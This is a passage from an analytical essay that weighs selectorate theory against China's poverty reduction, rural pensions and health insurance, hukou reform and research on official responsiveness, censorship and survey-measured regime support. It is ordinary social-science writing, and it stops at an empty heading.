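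| Poverty line | People covered | Earlier poverty rate | Later poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 1978 standard, $0.98 | Rural | 30.7% in 1978 | 7.1% in 1995 |
| China's 2010 standard, $2.30 | Rural | 97.5% in 1978 | 0.6% in 2019 |
| International line for extreme poverty, $1.90 | Everyone | 88.1% in 1981 | 0.3% in 2018 |
| Typical line in upper-middle-income countries, $5.50 | Everyone | No comparable figure | Almost 25% in 2018 |

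The claim that 770 million people left poverty depends on the 2010 standard, under which almost everyone in the countryside was poor in 1978. Under the 1978 standard, about 240 million people were poor that year, so at most that many could have left poverty. Under the poverty line of $5.50 a day, more than 300 million people were still poor in 2018.

Some economists raise the poverty line as a country grows richer, because people need more money to take part in ordinary life. Lugo and her co-authors cite one such estimate, in which China's poverty rate fell only from 24% in 1985 to 16% in 2013.

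In June 2025 the international line for extreme poverty rose from $2.15 to $3.00, according to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). The line for upper-middle-income countries, which include China, is now $8.30 (ProPakistani, *44.7% Pakistanis Living Below Poverty Line*, 2025). Income estimates changed at the same time, according to Our World in Data, so the higher lines are not simply a stricter test, and counts from before and after the update are not comparable.

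### From farming to factory work

The table below uses official counts to show how much poverty fell in each period under the 2010 standard. The last column draws on household surveys whose dates do not match the periods exactly.

| Period | Fall in the number of rural poor | Main sources of higher income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1990 | 112 million | Household farming, higher crop prices, rural industry |
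| 1990–2000 | 196 million | Farming at first, then industry and services |
| 2000–2010 | 296 million | Factory and service jobs, migration |
| 2010–2013 | 84 million | Money from migrant relatives and the state |
| 2013–2019 | 76 million | Payments from the state, fewer children per household |

The early reforms look unimpressive under the 2010 standard because they mostly helped people who were far below it. Under the 1978 standard, the number of poor people fell by 185 million, or about three quarters, between 1978 and 1995. Farm reform therefore gets more credit when the poverty line is low, and migration and exports get more when it is high.

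Farm reform raised output quickly. In 1979 the state raised the price it paid for quota grain by about a fifth, and household farming replaced the communes over the next few years. Between 1978 and 1984, grain yields per hectare rose by 43% and the real value of farm output rose by more than half. The economist Justin Lin (1992) attributed almost half of the growth in crop output over those years to the switch to household farming.

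Farms now needed fewer workers, but restrictions on movement kept most people out of the cities. Many found jobs in factories and shops owned by townships and villages. These businesses employed 28 million people in 1978 and 123 million in 1992. Migration accelerated in the late 1990s, and China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 opened more foreign markets to its factories. By 2018, about 172 million rural people were working outside their home townships.

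*The Impact of Growth and Inequality on Rural Poverty in China*, which compares several poverty lines and measures, finds that rural poverty rose for part of the period between the late 1980s and the late 1990s.

Smaller families also reduced poverty, since each worker had fewer people to support. Lugo and her colleagues calculate that this accounted for 7 of the 22 percentage points by which rural poverty fell between 1988 and 1995. The birth rate had been falling since the 1960s, and the government later enforced strict birth limits, so part of the fall in poverty came from a coercive policy.

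### The countryside's share of the fall

Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen asked how much of the fall in national poverty happened within the countryside and how much came from people moving to cities. Let s be the share of the population living in cities, and P(r) and P(u) the rural and urban poverty rates. The change in the national rate is then

The change in China's national poverty rate equals (1 − s) × change in P(r) + s × change in P(u) + [P(u) − P(r)] × change in s + an interaction term, where P(r) and P(u) are the rural and urban poverty rates and s is the urban share of the population.

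The third term measures the effect of people moving from places with more poverty to places with less. The interaction term arises because poverty rates and the urban share change at the same time.

According to Lugo and colleagues' summary of the results, lower poverty within rural areas accounted for about 75% of the national fall in poverty between 1980 and the early 2000s, and the shift to cities for 20–24%. The second figure understates the effect of migration, because if a woman takes a factory job and sends money home, her parents' escape from poverty counts as a fall in rural poverty.

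Ravallion and Chen, in *China's (uneven) progress against poverty*, also conclude that agriculture did far more for the poor than industry or services. The 2007 journal version reports that taxing farmers hurt the poor and local government spending helped them, while foreign trade had little effect in the short term. Their data end in 2001, before the export boom had much chance to reach poorer villages.

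### Removing harmful policies

Much of the early gain came from ending policies that had kept farmers poor. The communes had given them little reason to work hard, the state had forced them to sell grain at low prices, and the household registration system had kept them out of better-paid city jobs. Relaxing these rules required little public spending. Raising crop prices did cost the state money, but partly by reducing the hidden tax that low prices had imposed on farmers.

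The reforms would probably have reduced poverty less without the public goods the state had paid for before 1978. According to the World Bank study, primary school enrolment had reached 96% by 1978 and people were healthy for such a poor country. Farmers also benefited from irrigation works and improved seeds that the state had developed under Mao.

China's poverty reduction was unusual because the country grew so fast for so long, not because it was especially good at turning growth into poverty reduction. Each percentage point of growth in income per head came with a fall of about 0.27 percentage points in the rate of extreme poverty, less than in Brazil, Indonesia or Pakistan. Inequality also rose, with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 100 (one person receives everything), increasing from 30 in the mid-1980s to 49 in 2008. This is roughly what one would expect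 of a government that wanted growth and gave no special priority to the poor.

A selfish ruler may want growth because it gives him more to tax. China's output per head grew by 8.4% a year between 1978 and 2019, which made it about 27 times as large. A ruler who took 30% of output at the start and only 10% at the end would still collect about nine times as much per person. If he expected to stay in power for a long time, as selectorate theory predicts for China's leaders, he would also have good reason to wait for the extra revenue.

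This argument could explain most of the fall in poverty without assuming that leaders cared about the poor. It explains the timing less well, because Mao also had a small coalition and could have enlarged his tax base in the same way. Gallagher and Hanson's explanation, that reformers gradually brought people who gained from markets into the Central Committee, fits the timing better. Under either explanation, the growth remains a puzzle for selectorate theory, but a different one from why the state would spend money on poor people.

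### Registering the remaining poor

By 2013 the people still below the 2010 poverty standard lived mainly in remote parts of central and western China, and many could not take the jobs that growth created. Earlier programmes had given money to poor counties and villages. Xi Jinping's government set out to find every poor household and raise its income above that standard by 2020. Each household also had to have schooling for its children, basic medical insurance, safe housing and safe drinking water.

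The statistics bureau estimated how many poor people each province had, and officials divided these estimates into quotas for lower levels of government. Provinces could exceed their quotas by up to 10%. About 800,000 officials then visited villages to decide which households to register. Few households had reliable income records, so the officials also looked at their homes and possessions. The first register covered nearly 90 million people in 128,000 villages.

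By early 2020 the party had also sent 2.9 million cadres, in 255,000 teams, to live and work in poor villages. They arranged jobs, loans, repairs and benefits for individual households. Party secretaries at every level were answerable for the results. Rich coastal areas had to help poor inland ones. For example, Yuanzhou, a district in the north-western region of Ningxia, received 61.6 million yuan from its partners in Fujian province in 2020, up from 5 million in 2012.

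According to official figures, the government resettled about 9.6 million registered poor people from villages that were too remote or had land that was too poor. In the designated poor counties, 14% of registered households obtained safe housing by moving and another 42% through repairs to dangerous homes.

The government designated 832 counties as poor. To leave the list, a county had to cut its poverty rate below 2%, or 3% in western China, and pass inspections by the province and outside evaluators. The last counties left in November 2020, and in February 2021 Xi declared that the campaign had lifted the last 98.99 million rural poor people out of poverty.

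Special anti-poverty funds totaled nearly 1.6 trillion yuan between 2013 and 2020, of which the central government supplied 660 billion. The total equals about 2,000 yuan per year for each of the 99 million people registered as poor, or almost two thirds of the 2019 poverty line. Since most of them already had some income, cash payments might have raised them above the line for less money, though cash alone would not have built roads or supplied clean water. Including loans and help from richer provinces, the campaign may have cost as much as 1% of GDP in 2020.

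### Errors and evaluations

Local officials sometimes registered the wrong people. In 2015 national auditors found that 3,119 people on the register in Mashan, a county in Guangxi, did not qualify. Of these, 343 were on the public payroll and about 2,450 had bought cars. The World Bank study confirms that the campaign included households that did not need help and missed others that did, and that officials had to repeat the registration. It adds that officials were under heavy pressure to meet their targets, so inspectors closely watched their claims that households had escaped poverty.

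The statistics bureau's household surveys provide some check on those claims, because they are separate from the local registers and also show a steep fall in poverty. But the bureau is part of the same government. The World Bank's estimates rely on tables the bureau supplies, and the main academic survey draws its sample from the bureau's. Surveys also can't reliably show whether the poverty rate is exactly zero, since they can miss a few isolated villages.

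Researchers know more about earlier programmes. Lingsheng Meng (2013) compared counties on either side of the cut-off for a programme that ran from 1994 to 2000, and found that it raised rural incomes by about 38%. The World Bank study also cites evidence that better-off households in poor counties may have gained more than poor ones.

According to the study, the data needed for a robust evaluation of the recent campaign's costs and benefits are not available. A first attempt, using provincial figures up to 2017, found that 10% more anti-poverty money per poor person reduced the poverty rate by only 0.16–0.77%. The true effect may be larger, because governments probably spent most where poverty was hardest to reduce.

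Economists also disagree about which sources of income mattered most. Lugo and her co-authors find that transfers (money from the state or relatives) became the main driver of poverty reduction after 2007. *Decomposition Analysis of Poverty Reduction in Rural China*, which covers 2007 to 2018, attributes most of the reduction to local wages and finds that public transfers reduced absolute but not relative poverty. Such results depend partly on how income is classified. The pay of a son working in Shanghai counts as wages if he is considered a member of his parents' household; otherwise, the money he sends home counts as a transfer.

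The government continued its support for five years after 2020 to keep people from falling back into poverty. Local officials monitor households with incomes below about one and a half times the poverty line and those hit by illness, accidents or disasters. The government says no large-scale return to poverty has occurred, but it relies heavily on reports from the officials responsible for preventing one.

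### How much the state paid for

Because these methods give different results, the table shows three rough estimates of how much of the fall in poverty between 1978 and 2019 came from state spending. All three estimates use the official count, under which the number of poor people fell by about 764 million.

| What state spending achieved | People | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Only the effect of public transfers in household surveys | 79 million | 10% |
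| The effect of public transfers up to 2013 and the entire fall after that | 117 million | 15% |
| The same, plus a third of the remaining fall | 333 million | 44% |

The first estimate starts with calculations for 2013 that Lugo and her colleagues reproduce, in which public transfers lowered the rural poverty rate by about 4.3 percentage points, or 41 million people. Money from relatives lowered it by 12 points. The estimate then adds half of the fall in poverty after 2013, because they attribute almost half of that fall to transfers, mainly public ones. It assumes that people would not have worked more or received more help from their families if the state had paid them less.

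The third estimate allows for roads, irrigation, schools and clinics that helped people earn more. The one-third share is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it for the whole period. The gains of most of the additional 216 million people are also weak evidence against selectorate theory, because spending that makes workers more productive brings in tax revenue.

The strongest evidence against the theory is therefore the aid to roughly 80 to 120 million people, many of whom were too old, ill or isolated to repay it in taxes. A ruler's supporters may use new roads, but they gain nothing from a farmer's pension or a rebuilt house in a mountain village, so the basic model predicts that the ruler will not pay for either.

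Defenders of the theory can point out that this help cost little relative to the size of China's economy, and that Xi may have funded it with revenue he did not need for his supporters. But Xi's personal priorities are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because minimum-income payments and the new rural pensions produced more than a third of the effect of public transfers in 2013. Both programs began under his predecessor, Hu Jintao, either nationwide or as pilots, between 2007 and 2009.

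## Health insurance, pensions and household registration

*Why do Authoritarian Regimes Provide Public Goods?* (Duckett and Wang, 2017) places China's rural residents outside both the winning coalition and the selectorate, and adds that the sick and elderly are least able to threaten the party. Yet the government began subsidising health insurance for rural residents in 2003 and pensions in 2009.

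### Rural health insurance

In Mao's time most villages ran cooperative medical schemes. These collapsed along with the communes, and by 1984 only about 5% of villages still had one. In 1997 the central government called for new voluntary schemes but did not fund them, and collecting contributions from farmers conflicted with its own orders against local fees.

Under the scheme that began in 2003, the central government and local governments each paid 10 yuan a year per member in poorer provinces, and households paid another 10. The government later merged the scheme with the insurance for city residents without formal jobs. By 2025 the subsidy was 700 yuan per member, and the lowest personal premium for the following year was 400 yuan, according to the Chongqing Medical Security Bureau's notice on resident health insurance (2025). Households still pay about a third of the cost. An elderly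 farmer on the minimum pension spends a fifth of a year's pension on the premium unless the state pays it for her.

The health insurance initially brought limited benefits. Wagstaff and colleagues (2009) found that members used more medical care but did not spend less of their own money on it.

### Rural pensions

Local governments had tried out rural pensions since the 1980s. Their schemes had 82 million members by 1998, but without state money they attracted mainly better-off farmers. Premier Zhu Rongji then blocked the schemes, apparently because he feared corruption and expensive bailouts.

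The new scheme started in a tenth of China's counties in 2009. It paid members over 60 a basic pension of at least 55 yuan a month. Younger members saved at least 100 yuan a year in personal accounts, and local governments added to them. The central government paid for the whole basic pension in central and western China and half of it in the east. The central government had hoped to cover everyone by 2020, but the scheme was nationwide by the end of 2012, partly because local leaders were evaluated on it.

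The table compares the schemes for employees with those for residents, who include farmers, children and people without formal jobs. Membership figures come from the *2025 National Bulletin on Ageing* by China's Ministry of Civil Affairs, hospital reimbursement rates from Huanqiu's 2026 report on health insurance in 2025, and average pensions from *Investing in people, in Rmb20 instalments*, an essay in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy.

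| 2025 | Resident schemes | Employee schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Members of health insurance | 942 million | 389 million |
| Share of eligible hospital costs covered | About 70% | About 80% |
| Members of pension scheme | 529 million | 547 million |
| People drawing a pension | 188 million | 152 million |
| Average monthly pension | 287 yuan | 3,498 yuan |

Health insurance now covers about 95% of the population, and the difference between the two reimbursement rates is fairly small. The rate for poor rural households is above 90%, higher than one would expect if the government simply rewarded political importance. But the rates apply only to treatments and drugs on the approved list, so patients pay a larger share of the bill than the rates imply.

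The gap in pensions is very large, but even a small pension matters to someone with almost no cash. Huang and Zhang (2021), in *The Power of Social Pensions*, found that the rural scheme raised household income and food spending, let older people do less farm work and lowered their mortality.

The resident pension scheme pays out about 650 billion yuan a year, at 287 yuan a month per recipient, and health subsidies of 700 yuan per member cost about 660 billion. The total is a little under 1% of GDP. Most of this is public money, though some of the pension spending comes from members' own savings. If China's leaders had divided the public money among 5,000 senior officials and generals, one plausible coalition, each would have received more than 200 million yuan a year. Under the argument from price, a ruler with so few supporters should divide the money this way.

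### Why the government adopted them

Duckett and Wang studied policy documents, leaders' speeches and academic papers, and interviewed people who had been close to the decisions. They conclude that officials and researchers kept the proposals under discussion for years, and that top leaders funded them once they seemed to solve an economic problem.

The Ministry of Health had been studying rural insurance since 1985 with foreign partners, including the RAND Corporation and UNICEF. This research showed that medical bills were impoverishing villagers. In 2000 the World Health Organization embarrassed China's leaders by ranking the country 188th of 191 for the fairness of its health financing, and the SARS epidemic of 2003 kept rural health on the agenda. A Japanese-funded project studied local pension schemes in eight counties between 2006 and 2008.

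The economic problem was China's dependence on exports. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, economists such as Justin Lin argued that growth should rely more on rural spending. The global crisis of 2008 strengthened their case, and Premier Wen Jiabao said at the launch of the pension scheme that farmers with a secure old age would dare to spend more. Officials still give this reason. One from the party's economic policy office said that higher basic pensions would "further boost household consumption capacity" (Wang 2025). The state could also afford the schemes, since its revenue had grown by 22% in 2001 alone.

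Duckett and Wang reject the view that fear of rebellion was the main reason. Farmers were protesting against fees and land seizures, but nobody seems to have demonstrated for pensions. In 2003 an official delegation recommended pensions to ease social conflict, but it may have mentioned stability only to win support for a policy it wanted for other reasons. To reduce discontent, the central government also told local governments in 2006 to offer social security to farmers who had lost their land.

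The case against the rebellion argument is good but not conclusive. A government that wants to prevent unrest will act before people protest, so the absence of protests about pensions is weak evidence that leaders did not fear them. The decisive meetings were closed, and public speeches are unreliable evidence of what leaders privately worried about.

The consumption argument also does not show that pensions are profitable for the state. If a pensioner spends every yuan and the government recovers a fifth of it in taxes, the government has still lost 80% of the money, although her spending may also raise other people's incomes. Larger pensions would be an obvious way to raise consumption if that were a pressing aim, because poor old people spend most of what they receive.

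### Twenty yuan more

The minimum pension rose to 163 yuan a month in 2026. Zheng Gongcheng, president of the China Social Security Society, says this is about a tenth of average rural income and less than the income the state guarantees to the rural poor. The minimum has not kept up with rural incomes, since the original 55 yuan was worth about 13% of the average in 2009.

The latest increase, of 20 yuan, drew unusual criticism at the annual meeting of the National People's Congress in March 2026. At least nine deputies called publicly for higher farmers' pensions, according to an essay translated in Pekingnology's *China's Farmers' Pensions and the Politics of Waiting* (2026). Some wanted 1,000 yuan a month by 2030, but with annual increases of 20 yuan, the minimum would not reach that level until about 2068. Neither the government's annual work report nor the new five-year plan promised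 a substantial rise.

World Journal reports that the increase costs 43.2 billion yuan a year. That would pay for about 380 km of expressway at recent prices. Zheng has proposed giving another 500 yuan a month to the 20 million rural people over 80, which would cost 120 billion yuan a year, or less than 0.1% of GDP. Ageing will make any pension promise more expensive, but China could plainly afford a more generous one, and its leaders have chosen to spend the money elsewhere.

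### How household registration works

Every Chinese citizen has a hukou, a registration in a particular place that children normally inherit from a parent. The government set up the system in the 1950s to limit migration. It classified people as agricultural or non-agricultural, and under Mao those with urban registration received grain rations, housing and jobs that farmers did not.

People have been able to move for work since the 1980s, but their access to many public services still depends on where they are registered. The Irish Times' *China's quiet reform could reshape life for hundreds of millions* (2026) reports that nearly 300 million people live and work in cities while registered elsewhere. Bonet's *'Hukou,' the invisible border that follows China's internal migrants* (2026) puts the number of people living outside their registered residence at nearly 358 million.

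A woman from a Henan village who works in Shanghai is supposed to join the employee insurance schemes through her employer. If she has no formal contract, she will probably stay in the cheaper resident schemes at home, which make it harder to claim for treatment in Shanghai. Her daughter may have to return to Henan for the university entrance examination, where she will compete for fewer places at the best universities, since many reserve places for local applicants. Giving up the village hukou is also a hard choice, because the hukou brings rights to farmland and a plot for a house.

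Migrant workers' children now have better access to primary and lower secondary school. The Ministry of Education says more than 95% of those at these levels attend public schools or private schools where the government pays for their places, but this figure covers only children who moved with their parents. At the 2020 census, about 42 million rural children were living apart from a parent who had migrated. Some were separated because the family could not produce documents the city demanded, such as a lease or an insurance record.

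The largest cities ration access with points. In Shanghai, a migrant needs 120 points for her children to take the city's senior secondary and university entrance examinations. A 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree gets 30 points for her age and 90 for the degree, so she qualifies. A cleaner of the same age without qualifications starts with 30 and gains 3 for each year of insurance contributions. At that rate she would need 30 years to reach 120, and she would start losing age points in her mid-forties. Beijing uses points to award the hukou itself. About 125,000 people applied in 2018, the first year, and some 6,000 succeeded.

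### Reform since 2014

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, abolished the distinction between agricultural and non-agricultural household registration (hukou). It opened registration in small cities to migrants but told cities with more than 5 million people to strictly control their population size. From 2016, residence permits gave migrants some local services without a local hukou, and in 2019 the central government told cities of up to 3 million to drop their restrictions on registration. As a result, a local hukou has become easiest to obtain in smaller cities, where it is least valuable.

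The State Council went further on 22 May 2026, with new guidelines that call for services to depend on where people live. These services include schools, entrance examinations, rental housing and basic medical care (The Straits Times, *China to expand public service access for migrant workers*). The guidelines also call for the "complete elimination" of hukou restrictions on employee social insurance (CNA, *China signals it will relax household registration restrictions*). By July, officials were pressing the largest cities to let self-employed and casual workers from elsewhere join local health insurance (Xinhua, 2026).

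The guidelines leave open how far Beijing and Shanghai will comply. They also leave open how governments will pay, as Mint's *How dismantling an old registration system could help China's economy* points out. City governments would bear much of the cost of new school places and hospital beds, and many existing residents object. Social Policy Blog's *Who Deserves Welfare?* (2026) describes a survey experiment in Shanghai in which having a local hukou mattered more to residents' views of who deserved welfare than having a job, living in the city or owning a home there.

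Jeremy Wallace's *Cities and Stability* (2014) offers a political explanation for this pattern. Autocrats often favour city dwellers because they can quickly gather to protest in the capital. But the benefits attract migrants, and larger cities are more dangerous to the regime in the long run. Hukou allowed China to favour its cities while keeping farmers out of them. Later, the government abolished the agricultural tax and spent more on the countryside, which gave people less reason to leave.

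Wallace's argument predicts the policy of opening small cities while keeping the largest ones closed, although the cost of services in large cities might have produced the same policy. The argument explains rural pensions less well. Migrants to cities like Shanghai are mostly under 60, so a pension can slow migration only indirectly, for example by making a son less worried about his parents' income.

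### Are tiered benefits public goods?

Retired officials receive the largest pensions. UDN's *Small Rise in Chinese Farmers' Pensions Highlights Inequality*, citing the *New York Times*, gives average monthly pensions in 2024 of 246 yuan for farmers, 3,825 for urban retirees and 6,446 for retired officials, or 26 times the farmers' average. These figures use different definitions from those in the table, but in both sets urban retirees receive more than 12 times as much as farmers.

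Part of the gap reflects contributions. Companies and their employees pay a large share of wages into the pension fund, and people who earn more usually get larger pensions in democracies too. Contributions explain less of the gap for officials, who paid nothing towards their pensions until a reform that took effect in 2014. They now contribute, but they also get a supplementary workplace pension, which only about 33 million company employees have.

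The premium for officials reaches far more people than any plausible winning coalition, although it looks like a private good. It also goes to teachers and doctors in public institutions, who have no more say than a factory worker in choosing the general secretary. Liu (2020), in *The Strategic Balance between the Public and Allies*, argues that autocrats give broad benefits to the public and exclusive ones to their allies, and compensate the allies when expanding public welfare makes their old privileges less special. This fits the tiers well if "allies" means the millions who staff the state, a much larger group than the winning coalition.

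Chinese cities introduced minimum-income payments, known as dibao, in the 1990s, largely for workers whom state companies had laid off, and the government extended them to the countryside in 2007. Jennifer Pan's *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) argues that urban officials steered dibao towards people they regarded as threats to order, such as former prisoners. The payments gave neighbourhood officials a reason to visit these recipients regularly and made the recipients dependent on the state. Pan calls this "repressive assistance" and finds that other residents resented it.

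Her evidence concerns cities, but most elderly people on dibao live in the countryside. In 2025 the Ministry of Civil Affairs counted 13.6 million of them there and 1.5 million in the cities. Surveillance of suspected troublemakers is unlikely to be the reason for supporting so many old villagers.

Strictly speaking, none of these payments is a public good, because the state can withhold a pension from one person while paying another. A farmer's pension mainly benefits the farmer and her family, whereas free vaccination also protects the neighbours. Treating pensions as private goods does not resolve the anomaly, because selectorate theory then predicts that the ruler will pay them to members of his coalition and give farmers nothing.

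Low rural pensions make the anomaly smaller, since the sacrifice is modest and officials receive far larger pensions. But they are weak evidence that a small coalition is the cause, because India's national government, which needs hundreds of millions of votes, has also long paid low pensions. Poor people in their sixties and seventies get only 200 rupees a month from it, worth less than 20 yuan, though many states add to this.

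A cheap scheme that covers everyone could come from leaders who concede only as much as they must to prevent rural unrest. It could equally come from ministries that won the argument for a pension but not for a generous one, or from leaders who care about the rural poor but care more about industry and defence. The existence of the farmers' pension is harder to explain with selectorate theory than its size.

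## Public support and the fear of protest

Elderly farmers cannot vote China's leaders out, but the leaders may still care what they think or worry that they might protest. A government has performance legitimacy when people accept it because it delivers results, and a ruler might pay farmers' pensions to gain that acceptance. Under responsive authoritarianism, unelected officials respond to citizens' demands to prevent protest or avoid punishment by their superiors. Scholars often combine the two explanations, since people who approve of a government have less reason to protest.

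### Approval and fear as motives

The two motives should lead to different spending. A leader who wants approval should favour benefits that many people notice and credit to him, even if those people could never cause trouble. If he fears protest, he should give most to people who can organise. As under the revolution constraint, he need not give anything to those who can't.

Farmers in their seventies, scattered across thousands of villages, would struggle to organise, so their pensions look more like an attempt to win approval than to prevent protest. But this doesn't explain why a ruler who depends on a tiny coalition would pay for the approval of people outside it. Their approval might make taxes and unpopular policies easier to enforce. If he wants it because popular regimes are harder to overthrow, seeking approval is a slower way of preventing revolt.

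In *What is the Nature of Authoritarian Regimes?*, MacDonald combines the two motives, predicting that a regime becomes more responsive when its legitimacy is low and its leaders expect to stay in power long. A popular regime has no need to respond, and one that may soon fall cannot wait years for the benefits of better schools. In his account, China met both conditions in the early 2000s, after the growth-first policies of the 1990s led to rural and urban unrest. He examined central transfers, local spending and services from 2002 to 2011 and found a marked shift towards public needs, including education and health care.

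MacDonald's evidence concerns services the state paid for, so it is more relevant to selectorate theory than most research on responsiveness. It is weaker evidence of leaders' motives, because Duckett and Wang found that leaders expanded rural pensions and insurance largely for economic reasons.

### Requests to county governments

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request for help on the websites of 2,103 county governments to test what makes local officials respond. The writer, a fictitious man with a common name, said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school. Their residential committee had told him they did not qualify for dibao, the minimum-income payment, and he asked the county to help them get it.

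A quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this request. For the others, the researchers added a threat or a claim of loyalty. In one version, the writer said that people nearby had the same problem and would try to "figure out what we can do together" if the county could not help. In another, he warned that he would have to report the problem to higher officials. In the last, he described himself as a long-standing party member who had always followed the party's leadership.

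| Message | Counties | Replied | Replied publicly | Gave detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 519 | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Threat of collective action | 525 | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| Threat to complain to superiors | 531 | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 528 | 36% | 25% | 18% |

Both threats clearly increased the number of replies, and the small difference between them could be chance. The four-point increase for claiming party loyalty was not statistically significant, but loyalty may still have an effect, since the margin of error runs from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of about 10. Claiming loyalty did increase replies in counties with active forums.

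The weak result for loyalty fits selectorate theory quite well. Ordinary party members belong to the selectorate, but a county leader has little reason to favour members who cannot affect his career. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that the regime's core supporters may be a much smaller group than its loyal members.

The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to answer in public. They made 76% of their replies to the threat publicly viewable, compared with 66% of replies to the plain request. A public answer reaches everyone with the same grievance, whereas an official who expects a complaint to his superiors may prefer to settle the matter quietly.

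A protest puts pressure on a county official from both below and above, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare the two. Because a large protest can ruin his evaluation, he may fear the city's party committee more than the protesters. Chen and his co-authors add that unrest disrupts an official's work and may scare off businesses that he profits from. The experiment therefore doesn't show that county officials expected a revolt, though their superiors may well fear one, since they penalise protests so heavily.

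Chen and colleagues measured only replies, which take a few minutes and cost almost nothing, while a pension scheme costs hundreds of billions of yuan a year. Even when threatened with collective action, 58% of counties did not reply. Dibao may also be an unusual case. If urban officials use it to watch suspected troublemakers, as Pan later argued, threats may work better in a request for dibao than in one for a paved road.

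Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sent more than 1,200 realistic appeals to the "Mayor's Mailbox", through which Chinese citizens can contact city leaders. They found that officials were about as responsive as those in similar institutions in democracies. Cities with more developed economies and more intense social conflict had better service. Distelhorst and Hou explain this responsiveness partly by the government's need for information, since people stop writing if nobody answers and the government no longer learns what is going wrong. On this account, officials may answer letters even when no protest is likely.

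Officials' responses also depend on who is asking. In an earlier experiment, Distelhorst and Hou (2014) found that local officials were 33% less likely to help people with Muslim names than people whose names did not suggest an ethnic minority.

### What censors remove

Censorship in China suggests that the government fears protest more than criticism. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors often left harsh criticism of leaders and policies online, but they tended to remove posts about events that might lead to protests, even when the writers supported the government. The researchers later submitted their own posts to 100 websites and found the same pattern (2014).

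Their explanation is that criticism tells the government what is going wrong, while organised crowds threaten it. Other researchers have since found that censors are less selective, or less obedient, than this suggests:

- Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) pointed out that some of the surviving criticism came from consultations in which the government had asked for comments. After accounting for these, they found that censors also targeted criticism.
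- Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) found millions of posts about protests still on Weibo, a microblogging service, in data from 2009 to 2013. They argue that the government tolerates such posts partly because they help it monitor unrest and local officials.
- Blake Miller (2018) studied documents leaked from Weibo's parent company and found that it had disobeyed about 16% of the government's censorship orders, partly because it did not want to be stricter than a competitor.

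Most of this evidence predates the tighter controls of Xi Jinping's later years, so criticism that survived in 2011 might not survive now.

Even if King, Pan and Roberts are right about the fear of collective action, their finding does little to show whether that fear leads China's leaders to pay for public goods such as clinics. Deleting a call to protest is far cheaper than removing the grievance behind it. The finding does support Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's claim that autocrats restrict whatever helps opponents organise.

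### Satisfaction with the government

Opinion surveys suggest that public goods win approval for the Chinese government. Harvard's Ash Center surveyed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from about 86% to 93%, and satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from about 44% to 70%. People in poorer inland areas reported some of the larger increases, as one would expect if new pensions and insurance had won their approval.

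These figures fit poorly with MacDonald's theory, however, because 86% satisfaction in 2003 does not suggest low legitimacy. Either the central government never lacked support, and so had little need to become responsive, or people were overstating their satisfaction. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* also warns that the numbers may not reflect the government's performance.

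In *Public Goods and Regime Support in Urban China*, Dickson, Landry and colleagues (2016) compared cities with different levels of public goods. They found that support for the regime was higher where provision was better, and that the effect was larger for local government than for the centre. This is the most direct evidence for performance legitimacy, but it covers only cities, so it is of little use for explaining farmers' pensions.

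Other sources of approval are hard to rule out. Truex (2025) reports in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* that growth in a person's own income is a particularly important driver of support. Chinese governments also present the central leadership as virtuous and blame failures on corrupt local officials. A farmer who receives a pension might therefore have praised Beijing without it, because his son earns more in Shanghai or because state television says Beijing cares about him.

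In *Political Trust in China*, Lianjiang Li (2025) questions what people mean when they say they trust the government. Because they cannot withdraw their trust at an election, he regards their trust as a hope that the government will do right, which places the government under no obligation.

### Letting respondents hide their answers

People may also be afraid to answer honestly. One way to detect this is to count refusals to answer. Xiaoxiao Shen and Truex (*In Search of Self-Censorship*, 2020) compared refusals and "don't know" answers on questions about the regime with those on less sensitive political questions. They estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their views of the regime. This method misses people who lie in their answers.

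A list experiment lets people be honest without revealing their individual answers. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked one group how many, but not which, of four items they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. They asked another group the same question with the central government added to the list. If the first group trusts 2.00 items on average and the second 2.77, about 77% of people trust the central government.

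The table compares the main results. They include those of Wenfang Tang's experiment, which Nicholson and Huang summarise, and those of Carter, Carter and Schick, whose work Truex discusses.

| Researchers and survey date | Opinion | Asked directly | In a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% |
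| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts local government | 72% | 67% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Supports removing the presidential term limit | 60% | 37% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick, 2020 | Considers China's system of government best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

All these experiments found some exaggeration, but the amount varied. Tang interviewed a national sample face to face, whereas the others used online samples, which tend to be younger and better educated. Respondents may also worry about online surveillance, in which case even the lower figures are too high. List experiments are also imprecise. Nicholson and Huang estimated that 67% of respondents trusted local government, but the margin of error included 50%, so they could not be sure that a majority did.

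People also exaggerate for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang found that the more people cared about making a good impression, the more they overstated their trust in the central government. Truex concludes that the party still has broad support, though not the near-unanimous support it often claims.

Nearly 40% of the people in Carter, Carter and Schick's experiment indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting. If fear already deters so many people, the government has less need to win their approval or settle their grievances by providing public goods, which weakens both explanations.

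### Do pensions and insurance increase trust?

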